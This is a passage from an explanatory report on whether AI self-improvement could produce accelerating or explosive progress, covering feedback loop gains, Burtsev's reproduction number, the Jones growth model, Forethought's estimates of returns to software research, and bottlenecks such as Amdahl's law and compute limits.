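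*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) builds a fuller model around a number similar to k, called the "recursive reproduction number." It is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder as capability rises, whereas k in the example above combines everything in one figure. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if the recursive reproduction number is above one, and weakens if it is below one.

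Burtsev's simulations, which use illustrative settings, show that feedback can speed up progress a great deal even below that threshold. Without feedback, AI reaches one capability level after 24 years and a higher one after 96. Feedback that stays below the threshold throughout shortens those times to about 21 and 74 years. The second time falls by much more because the speed-up has longer to accumulate.

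The value of k also depends on whose improvements one counts. For example, two equally advanced companies might use each other's published ideas and software, so that each company's gain consists of 10 from its own people, 0.6 times its own last gain and 0.5 times the other company's last gain. A company that looked only at its own work would calculate a k of 0.6 and see no danger of runaway growth. But for the two together k is 1.1, and their gains rise without limit. Burtsev proves more generally that a whole research field can pass the threshold while every organisation in it remains below.

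### Identical curves with different causes

Series-like growth can also be geometric if the outside gains themselves grow by a constant factor. Suppose a company employs 50 percent more researchers in each period, and they supply gains of 0.5, 0.75, 1.125 and 1.6875. Starting from 1, the level rises to 1.5, 2.25, 3.38 and 5.06. These are the same numbers as for p = 1 in the earlier table, but here no gain affected another. Someone who saw only the levels could not tell whether the growth came from a feedback loop or from hiring more researchers.

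Yudkowsky's windfall test does separate the two versions. If the company starts with one extra unit, the payroll version ends one unit higher, at 6.06. In the feedback version the extra unit grows along with everything else, and the level ends twice as high, at 10.13. Holding the payroll fixed would also separate them, since the level would then rise in a straight line in the payroll version and grow as before in the feedback version. This is why self-sustaining acceleration is defined with labour, compute and other outside inputs held fixed.

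Companies have been increasing those inputs. According to *Trends in AI* by the research group Epoch AI, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Such growth in spending can produce a geometric curve even if no AI system helps with the research.

Algorithmic efficiency is a less obvious case, because it comes from ideas rather than purchases. In a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assume that it tripled each year and estimate that research effort grew about as fast. They partly assumed the figure for effort, since companies don't publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI models. If that figure is about right, the growth in effort could explain the steady growth in efficiency without any contribution from AI.

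Burtsev concludes that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplifying improvement. More money and staff can produce fast progress while the reproduction number is below one. A system whose reproduction number is just above one may amplify its gains too slowly at first for anyone to notice. An unbroken exponential trend is also only weak evidence against AI feedback, because AI help might be offsetting a slowdown in outside inputs.

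### How the measuring scale changes the shape

Whether progress counts as geometric also depends on the units. Ord explains this with Elo ratings, which rank chess players and programs. The ratings are based on a measure of strength, defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. Elo is the logarithm of that strength, scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 100 points a year therefore improves linearly in Elo, while its strength grows by a factor of about 1.8 each year. Ord complains that some papers describe chess AI as improving only linearly, when the same results would equally justify calling the improvement exponential.

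Reliability has the same ambiguity. If a system makes a mistake once in every 10 tasks, then once in 20, then once in 40, the average number of tasks between mistakes doubles each time, but the success rate rises by less each time, from 90 percent to 95 to 97.5. Ord points out that if mistakes stopped altogether on some date, the number of tasks between them would become infinite, while the success rate would only reach 100 percent.

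Ord thinks METR's "time horizon" behaves somewhat like the number of tasks between mistakes. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that an AI system has a set chance of completing, such as 50 percent. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR tests, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

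Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows how such choices affect published results. Epoch AI compared several growth curves on four measures of capability, and took the logarithm of METR's time horizons before fitting the curves. On that scale, a straight line means that the hours grow exponentially, and an exponential curve means that the logarithm of the hours grows exponentially. Three of the four measures showed that progress had sped up. A pair of straight lines described the data best, and the line for "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, was two to three times as steep as the line for earlier models. For time horizons, that means a change from one geometric rate to a higher one.

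The change of slope coincided with new training methods and with developers letting models use more compute to answer each question. It could have happened without AI contributing to AI research. The researchers also found that other curves, including some that keep getting steeper, fitted individual measures well, so two straight lines are not the only reasonable way to read the data.

One of the four measures is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. The best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year by Epoch AI's estimate, while training compute grew geometrically. The points have no natural size, so this pattern does not by itself show diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the index, which makes 14 points a year equal to growth by a factor of about 1.2 million, but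 neither figure measures how much more useful the models have become.

Some results do not depend on which capability scale is used. On Cunningham and colleagues' exponential scale, a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by about 6.5 percent. Measuring capability by the square root of its value on that scale would halve this figure to about 3.25 percent, but a 1 percent rise in capability would then have twice the effect on research effort. The loop gain multiplies the two effects, so the halving and doubling cancel out. The loop must still begin and end with the same quantity, in this case algorithmic efficiency.

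The loop-gain example describes different growth if its units are logarithmic, with every 10 points representing a doubling of capability. With k = 0, which looked like plain addition, capability then doubles in every round, so progress is geometric without any feedback. With k = 0.5, the gains level off at 20 points per round, so capability eventually quadruples in every round, which is still geometric growth but at a higher rate. With k = 1, capability grows by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16 in the first four rounds, and with k = 1.2, by factors of about 2, 4.6, 12.5 and 41. In both cases the percentage rate keeps rising, so the growth is super-exponential.

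On a logarithmic scale, then, a k between zero and one moves progress from one geometric rate to a faster one, and a k of one or more makes it super-exponential. Neither is the change from slow to geometric growth that the forecasters describe. The logarithmic reading suits much of the debate because researchers often track capability this way. Burtsev, for instance, measures it by the logarithm of how far the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks has fallen.

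Ord gives an example very close to k = 1 on a logarithmic scale, in which a measure of intelligence grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after. If the pattern continued for a year, the measure would grow about 310-fold, compared with about 3-fold at a steady 10 percent a month. This growth is super-exponential, but it does not approach infinity at any particular date. Ord shows that taking logarithms can turn super-exponential growth into something slower, but cannot make a quantity that approaches infinity by some date stay finite, because its logarithm also rises without limit before that date.

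### Slow geometric growth and fast ordinary growth

Geometric growth can be slow. The man in Yudkowsky's story who reinvests most of his interest has a true feedback loop, but at 4 percent a year his $100,000 takes almost 18 years to double. Someone who starts with the same sum, earns no interest and adds $10,000 a year stays ahead of him for 42 years. Yudkowsky also considers a man who invests only 0.1 percent of everything he earns, a sustained feedback loop so weak that its effects would take a very long time to show. AI could likewise make progress geometric without anyone noticing for decades.

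Progress can also become dangerously fast without its curve changing shape. Ord takes the path AI would have followed with human researchers alone, A(t), and supposes that AI help turns it into A(10t), the same path at ten times the speed. A linear or exponential path would keep its form, but each year would bring a decade of human-only progress. Algorithmic efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year on average since GPT-2, and ten years at that rate would multiply it by roughly 9,500. Ord worries that safety research, careful decisions inside companies and society's ability to respond might not speed up as much.

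Feedback below the runaway threshold could be enough to cause this. If k is 0.9 on a logarithmic scale, the multiplier 1/(1 − k) is 10, and progress eventually runs at ten times its former speed. Getting nine-tenths of the way there would take 22 rounds, which might take a long time if each round means training a new model. A company that measured its loop gain at 0.9 could correctly report that growth was not running away, but it would still need to prepare for a decade of progress in a single year.

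## Feedback against diminishing returns

A better AI system can speed up research, but each improvement also uses up one of the easier ideas. Whether the loop gain is above or below one depends on which effect is stronger. Economists have long studied the second effect, because the number of researchers grew exponentially over the twentieth century while economic growth stayed roughly constant.

### The Jones model

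The economist Charles Jones explained this pattern in 1995 with a model that several recent studies of recursive self-improvement have adopted. Ord writes its central equation as:

increase in A per unit of time = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which in work on AI usually means algorithmic efficiency. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each one. The exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta) describe two kinds of diminishing returns.

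The first kind, which economists call "stepping on toes", comes from duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate at which they produce improvements. If λ is 0.5, it multiplies that rate by only 1.41, because some researchers repeat one another's work and others spend their time coordinating. The second kind, "fishing out", comes from ideas getting harder to find. If β were zero, a team of constant size would raise A by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, that percentage halves each time A quadruples.

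With a fixed number of researchers and any β above zero, growth is therefore slower than geometric. If β is 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes a year, the second takes 1.4 years and the third takes two. Growth stays geometric only if the number of researchers keeps rising. The growth rate of A then settles at λ/β times the growth rate of L, so with λ at 1 and β at 0.5, a workforce growing by 10 percent a year supports technological growth of about 20 percent a year. Jones suggested that better technology had allowed the population to grow, and that population growth had then kept technology improving.

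In this model, steady geometric progress before AI gave much help is compatible with strongly diminishing returns, because hiring hides them.

### Replacing human researchers with AI

Now suppose that AI can do all the research. The amount of labour then depends on how much computing power the AI systems have and how efficiently they use it:

L = C × A

Here C is computing power. If an AI researcher needs half as much computing power to run, the same chips can run twice as many. Putting this into the Jones equation gives:

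increase in A per unit of time = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The exponent on A has risen from 1 − β to 1 + λ − β, because efficiency now also supplies labour. With computing power fixed, there are three possibilities:

- If λ is less than β, the exponent is below one and percentage growth slows down, even though AI does all the work.
- If λ equals β, the exponent is exactly one and growth is geometric.
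- If λ is greater than β, the exponent is above one and percentage growth keeps rising. In the equation, A reaches infinity by a finite date.

Nothing in the model makes λ and β exactly equal, since λ depends on how well researchers divide up their work and β depends on how quickly good ideas run out.

The substitution is older than the recent studies. Ord credits Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and later Hans Moravec, with making it in models where AI labour helps improve chips faster. He points out that the model describes a growing number of equally able researchers, so "labour explosion" is a better name for the result than "intelligence explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

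The exponent can exceed one even if AI doesn't do all the work. Suppose human and AI researchers are interchangeable, the number of humans is fixed, and AI supplies a fraction s of the combined effort. A 1 percent rise in efficiency then raises total effort by s percent, and the exponent becomes 1 + sλ − β, which exceeds one when s is greater than β/λ. If λ is 1, AI must supply more than half the effort when β is 0.5, and more than nine-tenths when β is 0.9. If β is greater than λ, no share is enough. AI can therefore start contributing long before acceleration becomes self-sustaining, and self-sustaining acceleration may begin before full automation or never begin.

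### Two different numbers called r

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the non-profit research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson try to estimate which side of the boundary AI research is on. They ask what would happen if AI had fully automated its own research and computing power then stayed fixed.

In a simple example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles and the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next two doublings require 6 and 18 papers, they take 3 and 4.5 months, so progress keeps slowing. If they require only 3 and 4.5 papers, they take 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings take a total of eight months. Growth is geometric when each doubling requires exactly twice as many papers as the last, because every doubling then takes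 two months.

Forethought summarises this with r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. The boundary is again one. In the example, r is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second.

Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent 1 + λ − β. In the Jones model, Forethought's r is the ratio λ/β. Both are above one when λ is greater than β and below one when λ is less than β, but their values generally differ, as this table shows for λ = 1.

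| β | Ord's r | Forethought's r | Growth when AI does all the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | A straight line |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | Faster than a straight line, slower than geometric |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Geometric |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | Super-exponential |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 4 | Super-exponential |

An r of 0.5 therefore means growth by equal additions in one paper and by increasingly large additions in the other. Ord's r also stays below 2 in the Jones model, because λ is at most 1 and β is above zero, while Forethought's r has no upper limit.

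### Estimates from the history of software

Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β before AI automates anything. In steady growth, it equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this estimate as the conventional way to predict an explosion. If algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown, the returns to research may be strong enough to overcome its increasing difficulty.

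Forethought collected the following central estimates. Epoch AI produced the first five, and Eth and Davidson worked out the last one themselves.

| Field | Forethought's r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (how little data it needs) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |
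| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to image recognition, the field closest to current AI. Epoch AI compared the growth in training efficiency from 2012 to 2022 with the number of researchers in the field. The central value is 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. At 1.4, each doubling would take 82 percent as long as the one before, but at 0.8 it would take 19 percent longer.

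The estimate for algorithms in general is much weaker. It divides a typical improvement of 28 percent a year by growth of about 7 percent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, and the authors call its assumptions questionable. They also mention an unpublished preliminary analysis by Epoch AI, which suggested that r is at least as high for language models as for image recognition.

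Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures. Better training methods multiply the benefits of other improvements, such as faster ways of running a model, and might as much as double r. New capabilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. This gives a best guess of roughly 1 to 4. But researchers made this progress while their supply of computing power was growing, which let them run more and larger experiments. To allow for fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lower the range to about 0.5 to 2.

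Those limits lead to very different outcomes. If the first doubling takes a month, software improves 13-fold in a year when r is 0.5. When r is 2, the equation reaches infinity in under three and a half months. The adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and each is large enough to change the prediction from slowing progress to an explosion, or the reverse. The image recognition data also measure the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to run each one. Forethought's conclusion that an explosion is "at least decently likely" under its assumptions therefore rests heavily on judgement, and Forethought adds that nobody can be confident either way.

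Software progress could still be fast even if it fizzles. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. The paper compares this very roughly with the recent yearly improvement in leading AI systems from software, better hardware and higher spending combined.

They expect r to fall eventually, because further research would achieve nothing at the physical limits of fixed hardware. But they see little reason to think those limits lie just above the first system that can automate AI research. Humans are presumably just the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and such a system would probably need far more computing power to train than a human brain uses while growing up. If so, there is a lot of room for improvement, although this argument gives no figure for how quickly r would fall along the way.

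A high r is not enough by itself to set off a runaway process. Davidson earlier estimated r at about 7 for computer hardware in general and 5 for AI chips, though these figures may be too high. Chip progress still did not run away, because people supplied most of the research effort. If computers perhaps 100 times as fast would save Intel's engineers only one month in eighteen, as Yudkowsky guessed, then making computers 1 percent faster speeds up research by about 0.012 percent. Multiplied by an r of 7, this gives a loop gain of less than 0.1.

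Government policy might also keep progress roughly geometric, however strong the technical feedback is. Eth and Davidson suggest that governments could restrict AI research when it seemed too fast and relax the rules when it seemed too slow, much as they tightened and loosened restrictions during the COVID pandemic.

### Adding up the feedback loops

The substitution L = C × A assumes that AI labour rises exactly in proportion to efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this assumption by working with elasticities. In their model, algorithmic efficiency affects the discovery of further improvements in two ways. The direct effect includes ideas building on one another and ideas running out. The other effect goes through capability, since more efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, which then helps with research. With human labour and computing power fixed, acceleration is self-sustaining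 when:

direct effect of efficiency on discovery + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

Suppose a 1 percent rise in efficiency directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.5 percent. It also raises capability by 2 percent, and each 1 percent of extra capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.2 percent. The indirect effect through capability is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 percent, so the rate of discovery rises by 0.9 percent in total. This is less than the 1 percent rise in efficiency, so the growth rate of efficiency falls as efficiency rises. If each 1 percent of extra capability instead raised the rate of discovery by 0.3 percent, the total would be 1.1 percent and the growth rate would rise.

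Ord's exponent is a special case in which the direct effect is 1 − β and the loop through capability is λ. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found the direct effect alone to be well below one in industries from farming to semiconductors, and studies of software found the same. Self-sustaining acceleration in AI therefore depends on the loop through capability making up the shortfall.

One can also write the condition as the ratio of the loop's strength to the size of the gap. In the first example, the gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. In the second, the ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The ratio and the sum pass one at the same moment but differ everywhere else, just as the two versions of r do.

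The elasticity condition can be checked just by measuring how much a slightly better model increases research output now, without knowing exactly how people, AI systems and experiments combine to produce discoveries. The paper's rough calibration suggests that the feedback is still too weak to sustain acceleration but is getting stronger.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev's reproduction number is a similar ratio, but it splits the feedback into two parts:

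(potential feedback × fraction transmitted) ÷ rate at which research gets harder

The potential feedback is how much a gain in capability would speed up later research if nothing were lost in testing, integration or training. The fraction transmitted is the share that survives these steps and reaches a successor. This fraction can be large at a company with many people in its research process if they check and adopt the AI's contributions efficiently, and very small for a highly autonomous system if most of its results fail the checks. When capability is the logarithm of efficiency and the fraction transmitted is 1, Burtsev's number equals λ/β, the ratio Forethought calls r.

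In his simulations, capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the current approach to AI. He places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across economically or scientifically important tasks, at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8. He sets the pace so that, without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years, roughly in line with expert surveys. The scenarios differ only in the potential feedback.

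| Potential feedback | Reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Zero | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | Always below one | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | Slightly above one for a while | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | Above one until after AGI | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | Above one until after ASI | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

The third scenario matters most for the idea of a recursion threshold. By Burtsev's formula, the reproduction number starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06, and is above one only while capability rises from about 0.11 to 0.30. That brief period ends well before AGI, yet feedback brings AGI 11 years sooner and ASI 71 years sooner. Much of the gain comes while the number is below one, so it would be hard to tell from the capability curve when the number crossed one.

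In every scenario the number eventually falls below one, because Burtsev assumes that the difficulty of research grows without bound as capability approaches its limit of 1. Increasing difficulty can therefore end a period of self-amplification. A new scientific idea could raise the limit and start another period, so progress might come in several bursts. Burtsev had no measurements to base the feedback strengths on, so the years in the table are not forecasts.

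### Why more spending need not cross the threshold

In Burtsev's basic model, extra money and computing power speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. Suppose a company gains a small lead over the path it would otherwise have followed. Each year, increasing difficulty removes 10 percent of that lead and feedback restores 8 percent, so the reproduction number is 0.8. If the company doubles its research effort, it does twice as much research in a year, so difficulty removes 20 percent and feedback restores 16 percent. The ratio is still 0.8.

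In the Jones equation, too, doubling computing power multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ but leaves the exponent on A at 1 + λ − β.

In Burtsev's third scenario, the reproduction number rises at first as capability improves, so a company that spends more can still reach the self-amplifying stage sooner. More computing power can also raise the reproduction number itself if a shortage of experiments was keeping good ideas out of the next model. Once a system is above the threshold, extra spending can speed up the amplification only to a limit set by how long an improvement takes to return in a successor.

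### Several laboratories at once

To see how sharing between laboratories affects the pace of progress, Burtsev simulates three imaginary networks, all based on his third scenario.

In the first network, the laboratories share little and the leader starts with a reproduction number of exactly one. They reach AGI after 10.4 years and ASI after 16.5. In the second, three laboratories each have a reproduction number below one but share improvements freely. Although they put in 20 percent less research effort than in the reference scenario, they reach AGI after 9.8 years and ASI only 2.8 years later. The third network represents competing groups of countries, with 20 percent more effort than the reference scenario and weaker, uneven sharing. Each group is below one on its own, but the network as a whole starts at about 1.15. It reaches AGI after 9 years, the earliest of the three, and ASI 4.4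 years later.

The comparison shows that the network with the most effort does not necessarily make the fastest transition from AGI to ASI. The comparison does not isolate the effect of openness, because Burtsev also gave the networks different delays between an improvement and its return, from 0.3 years to one year.

### Feedback between sectors and through the economy

Different kinds of research can support one another in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues consider two kinds of software research, one that makes training more efficient and one that makes finished models cheaper to run. Making models cheaper to run provides more AI labour for research on training, and better training produces more capable models that find further savings.

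Suppose the total feedback is 0.8 within one kind of research and 0.5 within the other, so neither can sustain acceleration alone. Their gaps below one are 0.2 and 0.5, and the product of the gaps is 0.10. If the cross-effects are 0.3 in one direction and 0.4 in the other, their product is 0.12. Because this is greater than 0.10, the two kinds of research together can sustain acceleration. The authors suspect that the cross-effect through cheaper models is weak at present. In a test by METR, agents found easy ways to speed up the training of a small language model, but their progress almost stopped after spending a few thousand dollars.

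*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a network of research sectors across the economy. Progress in one sector raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes super-exponential when these technological and economic loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The same four economists describe the economic side in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, published in World Commerce Review. When AI can replace labour in enough tasks, growth is explosive if each dollar the economy spends on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

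A simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fitted to trends in AI progress, assumes that AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The model then reaches a singularity, meaning infinite output by a finite date, within six years. Fully automating software research is a far more demanding assumption than automating 5 percent of other work. Davidson and colleagues also report that the result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

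Outside money only speeds up AI progress, but if better AI earns the money that buys more chips, spending becomes part of the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues show that this can in principle sustain acceleration even without better algorithms, because more capable AI raises output, which pays for the training compute to make AI more capable still. The same loop can operate inside one company through its revenue.

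The strength of this feedback is hard to judge. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors fund much of their spending, so their budgets depend on expectations as well as current revenue. Effects on the wider economy have been small so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

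### If the elasticities change

Most of these models predict a whole growth curve by assuming that their exponents stay the same as AI improves. Forethought gives some reasons to expect a stable relationship. Researchers tend to find easier ideas first, and each idea usually improves software by some percentage rather than a fixed amount. Over several decades, the costs of transistors and solar panels have fallen by a fairly steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. But those figures measure production rather than research, and Forethought accepts that a mistake in this part of its model could overturn its conclusions.

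The predicted date of infinity is especially fragile. Any constant exponent above one produces such a date, but Ord's logarithmic example, in which the rate of improvement is proportional to A × log A, does not. The elasticity in this example slowly falls toward one but always stays above it. It is about 1.22 when A is 100 and 1.07 when A is a million. Starting from A = 2, successive doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 units of time. These times shrink too slowly for their total to stay finite, so A never reaches infinity. Researchers who measured the elasticity at 1.22 and treated it as constant would correctly conclude that growth was accelerating but wrongly predict a date of infinity.

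Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. A model with a singularity can still be useful if it describes a large part of the rise before some limit takes effect, much as an exponential curve can describe the early growth of a population.

The elasticity can also fall below one. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" because AI will probably improve some parts of model training more than others. If a training run spends half its computing power on each of two processes and AI can improve only one, making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed by 45 percent. Another tenfold improvement saves only a further 4.5 percent of the original amount. Some processes also have little room to improve. If the programs that control calculations on a chip already run at 50 percent of its maximum speed, for example, they can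 at most become twice as fast.

Even if algorithmic efficiency accelerates, broader abilities might not. AI could become very good at improving algorithms while improving much more slowly at skills with little training data. The best guess in the paper is that a given percentage gain in efficiency has a roughly constant effect on capability, because scores have followed a nearly straight line against the logarithm of training compute over a wide range.

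That guess assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training was about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. In an extreme version of this dependence on scale, capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic efficiency. With compute fixed at 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. If AI research works even partly like this, historical estimates exaggerate how far software could improve on fixed hardware.

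The same evidence can also be interpreted in a way that is more favorable to a software explosion. Developers may have found methods that suit large models because they kept getting more chips and had little reason to look for anything else. If the supply of compute stopped growing, people and AI systems would have a strong incentive to improve small training runs, as university laboratories with few chips already do.

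## Research work that AI cannot yet speed up

An AI research project includes work that AI does quickly, such as writing code, and work that it barely shortens, such as waiting for a training run to finish. As AI gets faster, the slow work takes up more of the schedule, until it mostly determines how long the project takes. AI can therefore do most of the work on a successor without completing it much sooner.

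### The arithmetic of slow tasks

Suppose a project takes ten weeks: nine for coding and analysis, and one for a training run in between. If AI makes all the coding and analysis instantaneous, the project still takes a week, so it goes at most ten times faster. If AI removes only five of the ten weeks, the project goes at most twice as fast. Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law:

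speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on work that AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster AI does that work.

| Share of original time AI speeds up | Whole project, if AI is ten times faster | Whole project, if AI is instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
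| 100% | 10 | No limit |

The limit in the last column rises slowly at first and then very steeply. If AI took over one more percentage point of the work each month, the limit would take 40 months to rise from 2 to 10, and only nine more to rise from 10 to 100. An outsider would see years of modest gains followed by a burst, and might conclude that AI had crossed a threshold, even though automation had advanced at a constant pace. The middle column shows no such burst, because the last few tasks matter that much only when AI is extremely fast as well as able to do nearly everything.

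The shares refer to the time each task took before AI, and they are easy to confuse with other percentages, such as the share of code that AI writes. If coding used to fill half of a researcher's day, a model that writes all the code instantly would at most double the pace of a fixed sequence of work, even though the company could truthfully report that AI writes 100 percent of its code.

### Weak links

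Charles Jones calls the slow tasks "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Jones expects economic growth to accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of the weak links.

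How much the weak links matter depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, tasks go together in fixed proportions, like nuts and bolts. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements, so a shortage of one holds back the rest. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, like tea and coffee, and plenty of one can replace the other.

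Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what happens if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of spending, while everything else stays the same:

gain in output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, this equals the limit in the last column of the table. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 percent. Making all cognitive work infinitely productive, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by 50 percent. With their preferred σ of 0.3, that gain is below 20 percent. Infinite productivity in 90 percent of the economy would then multiply output only 2.7 times, because the formula assumes that everyone else stays in their old jobs. In the ten-week project, by contrast, the researchers used the time they saved to start the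 next project.

The history of automation also suggests that automating new tasks raises productivity more than improving machines at tasks they already do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87 percent of their later productivity growth, even with machines improving as fast as they did. They used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly businesses automated tasks, and halving that rate weakens the result considerably. If the pattern holds in AI research, making a model better at coding would add less to research progress than enabling it to take over a new task.

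In their simulations, growth explodes only when the last weak links disappear. If 5 percent of tasks always need people, automating the rest multiplies output by about 3.6, and growth then falls back to the slow rate at which people improve. These figures describe a whole economy, including nursing and electrical repairs. AI research involves much less physical work, so it could lose most of its weak links sooner, though it would still depend on chips.

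### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter in 2026 as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to convert that increase into research output, in an analysis that some of his colleagues dispute. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In the simplest version of his analysis, research output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else. Eight times as much code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research per person.

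That version sets σ to one. Kwa's more general formula gives nearly the same answer for other values, provided researchers divide their time to produce the most research.

| σ between code and other work | Speed-up in coding that eightfold output implies | Share of time now spent coding | Research output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
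| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

If code is of little use without other work, sensible researchers spend less time on coding as it gets faster. Only an enormous speed-up could then explain an eightfold increase in code output, and it would free much of their day for other things. They spend more time on coding if code can replace other work, so a smaller speed-up explains the same increase. The two effects nearly cancel out.

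All three answers exceed the twofold limit for a fixed sequence in which coding takes half the time. In such a sequence, researchers could also use no more than twice as much code, because the other half of the work could at most double. Counting lines of code does not settle whether the proportions are fixed. Kwa concludes that they cannot be, but a sceptic can conclude from the same number that they nearly are and that most of the additional code is therefore of little use.

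Some of the extra code is probably waste. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Adjusting for the middle of that range, about 1.8, would cut Kwa's estimate to 2.1. Nate Rush, who also works at METR, suggested that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines for the same job and that about half of the code might have very little value. On those assumptions, staff would write 2.7 times as much useful code, and their output would be about 1.6 times as high. Some of the new code also goes into products rather than research, and staff may write more code because doing so has become enjoyable or because their employer counts it.

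Kwa replies that longer code cannot explain most of the recent rise. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and output then rose to 5.8 and later 8 times the old level. This is a fair answer to the complaint about length but not to the one about value, since people may attempt less important jobs as coding gets easier. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. AI help with planning or analysis would raise it.

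More productive researchers still have to share a limited number of chips. A rough rule from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt is that the pace of research rises with the 0.55 power of researchers' speed when compute stays fixed. If each researcher works 2.8 times as fast, research overall goes 1.8 times as fast. To double the pace of research, each researcher would have to work about 3.5 times as fast.

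### Whether researchers can replace experiments

Greenblatt's rule assumes that labour and compute can partly replace each other. Researchers can save compute by choosing experiments more carefully, but they may need a large experiment to find out whether an idea works. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the past choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs should raise its ratio of compute to staff by σ percent. The data contain 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year.

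The first calculation treats each unit of compute alike. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that the share of spending on wages fell. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means labour and compute are strong substitutes.

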